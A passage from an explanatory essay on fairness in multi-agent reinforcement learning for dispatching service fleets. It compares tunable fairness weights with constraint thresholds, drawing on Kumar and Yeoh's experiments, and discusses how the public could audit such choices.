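| Collecting parts to build units | 102, 17 | 99, 16 | 95, 16 | 13, 0 | 44, 4 |
| Early winners grow faster | 140, 4 | 108, 9 | 86, 5 | 47, 0.4 | 43, 2 |

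The split version did about as well as the joint one in most tests, so making the weight adjustable caused little or no loss in performance. In the last test the two made different compromises, partly because the selected models had different weights. The fair-only version was weaker in the more complex tests, probably because its value estimate came from a team that ignored fairness, and that estimate was less accurate once the agents behaved differently. FEN and SOTO were designed for agents that act independently, so their poor results with a central program are weak evidence of how well they work elsewhere.

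In the last test, Kumar and Yeoh ran split models with weights other than those used in training. A higher β made the outcome more equal, and a lower one raised the total. Three trained models came close to the full range of compromises they had found by training a model for every weight. Kumar and Yeoh recommend the joint version only when the designer already knows the weight and won't need to change it.

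An operator can also change the weight in Kumar and Yeoh's GIFF without any fairness training. But these experiments changed only the weight, so none of them tested whether an operator could protect a class by raising it after losing a third of the fleet.

### Who sets the number?

People other than those who choose the weight or threshold may want to check that choice. Residents can compare a threshold with the service records, as they can with the response-time promises that Liu and Garg studied. This check matters more in a shortage, because the weight stays at 144 while class B's rate drops from 50% to 30%. Ding and colleagues favour constraints for a similar reason, because a combined reward does not guarantee that any particular requirement is met.

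Fairness weights are also hard to compare between systems, because designers with the same priorities can end up using very different weights. Kumar and Yeoh selected all the models in the table above by a single standard, which counted total reward for 10% and low variance for 90%. The joint models that did best by that standard had been trained with fairness weights of 0.2 in three tests, 0.8 in another and 1 in the last.

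The argument for weights is that a threshold can hide how much performance is lost in meeting it. At a capacity of 60, the 50% floor lowers the total from 180 points to 140, a loss of 22%. At a capacity of 40, it lowers the total from 120 to 80, a loss of 33%, and class A's service rate falls to half its level on normal days. *Resilient Constrained Learning* points out more generally that designers often can't tell how a requirement affects performance until they have solved the learning problem. A weight limits the loss for each task served. With a bonus of 1.5 points per B task, the fleet will never give up more than 1.5 points to serve one, whereas a floor has no such limit.

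The split and fair-only versions estimate value and fairness separately, so auditors can also see how much each estimate contributed to a decision and whether a particular passenger or patient waited because of the fairness term.

A constrained method can provide both kinds of information. Ding and colleagues prove that the multiplier equals the reward lost by tightening a threshold slightly. In the running example, a city could publish the 50% floor and its current multiplier, 0.8 points of reward per percentage point. It should also publish the total loss, because the multiplier is the same at capacities of 60 and 40. Kumar and Yeoh report such a total in their homelessness study as the "price of fairness", the expected number of households returning to homelessness with the fairness adjustment divided by the number without it. A ratio of 1.05 means 5% more households becoming homeless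 again, which the public can debate more easily than a value of β.

Floors that loosen automatically complicate this division, because the public sees a threshold but the penalty for loosening it is another weight. A designer who lowers α from 400 to 200 would cut class B's floor in the running example from 30% to 10%. A published rule that ties the floor to the number of working drones avoids that problem, and officials can debate it before a shortage starts. Kumar and Yeoh advise choosing the fairness measure with everyone's interests in mind, because those who are better off may lose some of what they have. In a shortage under the 50% floor, those are the people waiting for class A tasks, and they should know beforehand that keeping the promise to class B reduces their own service.
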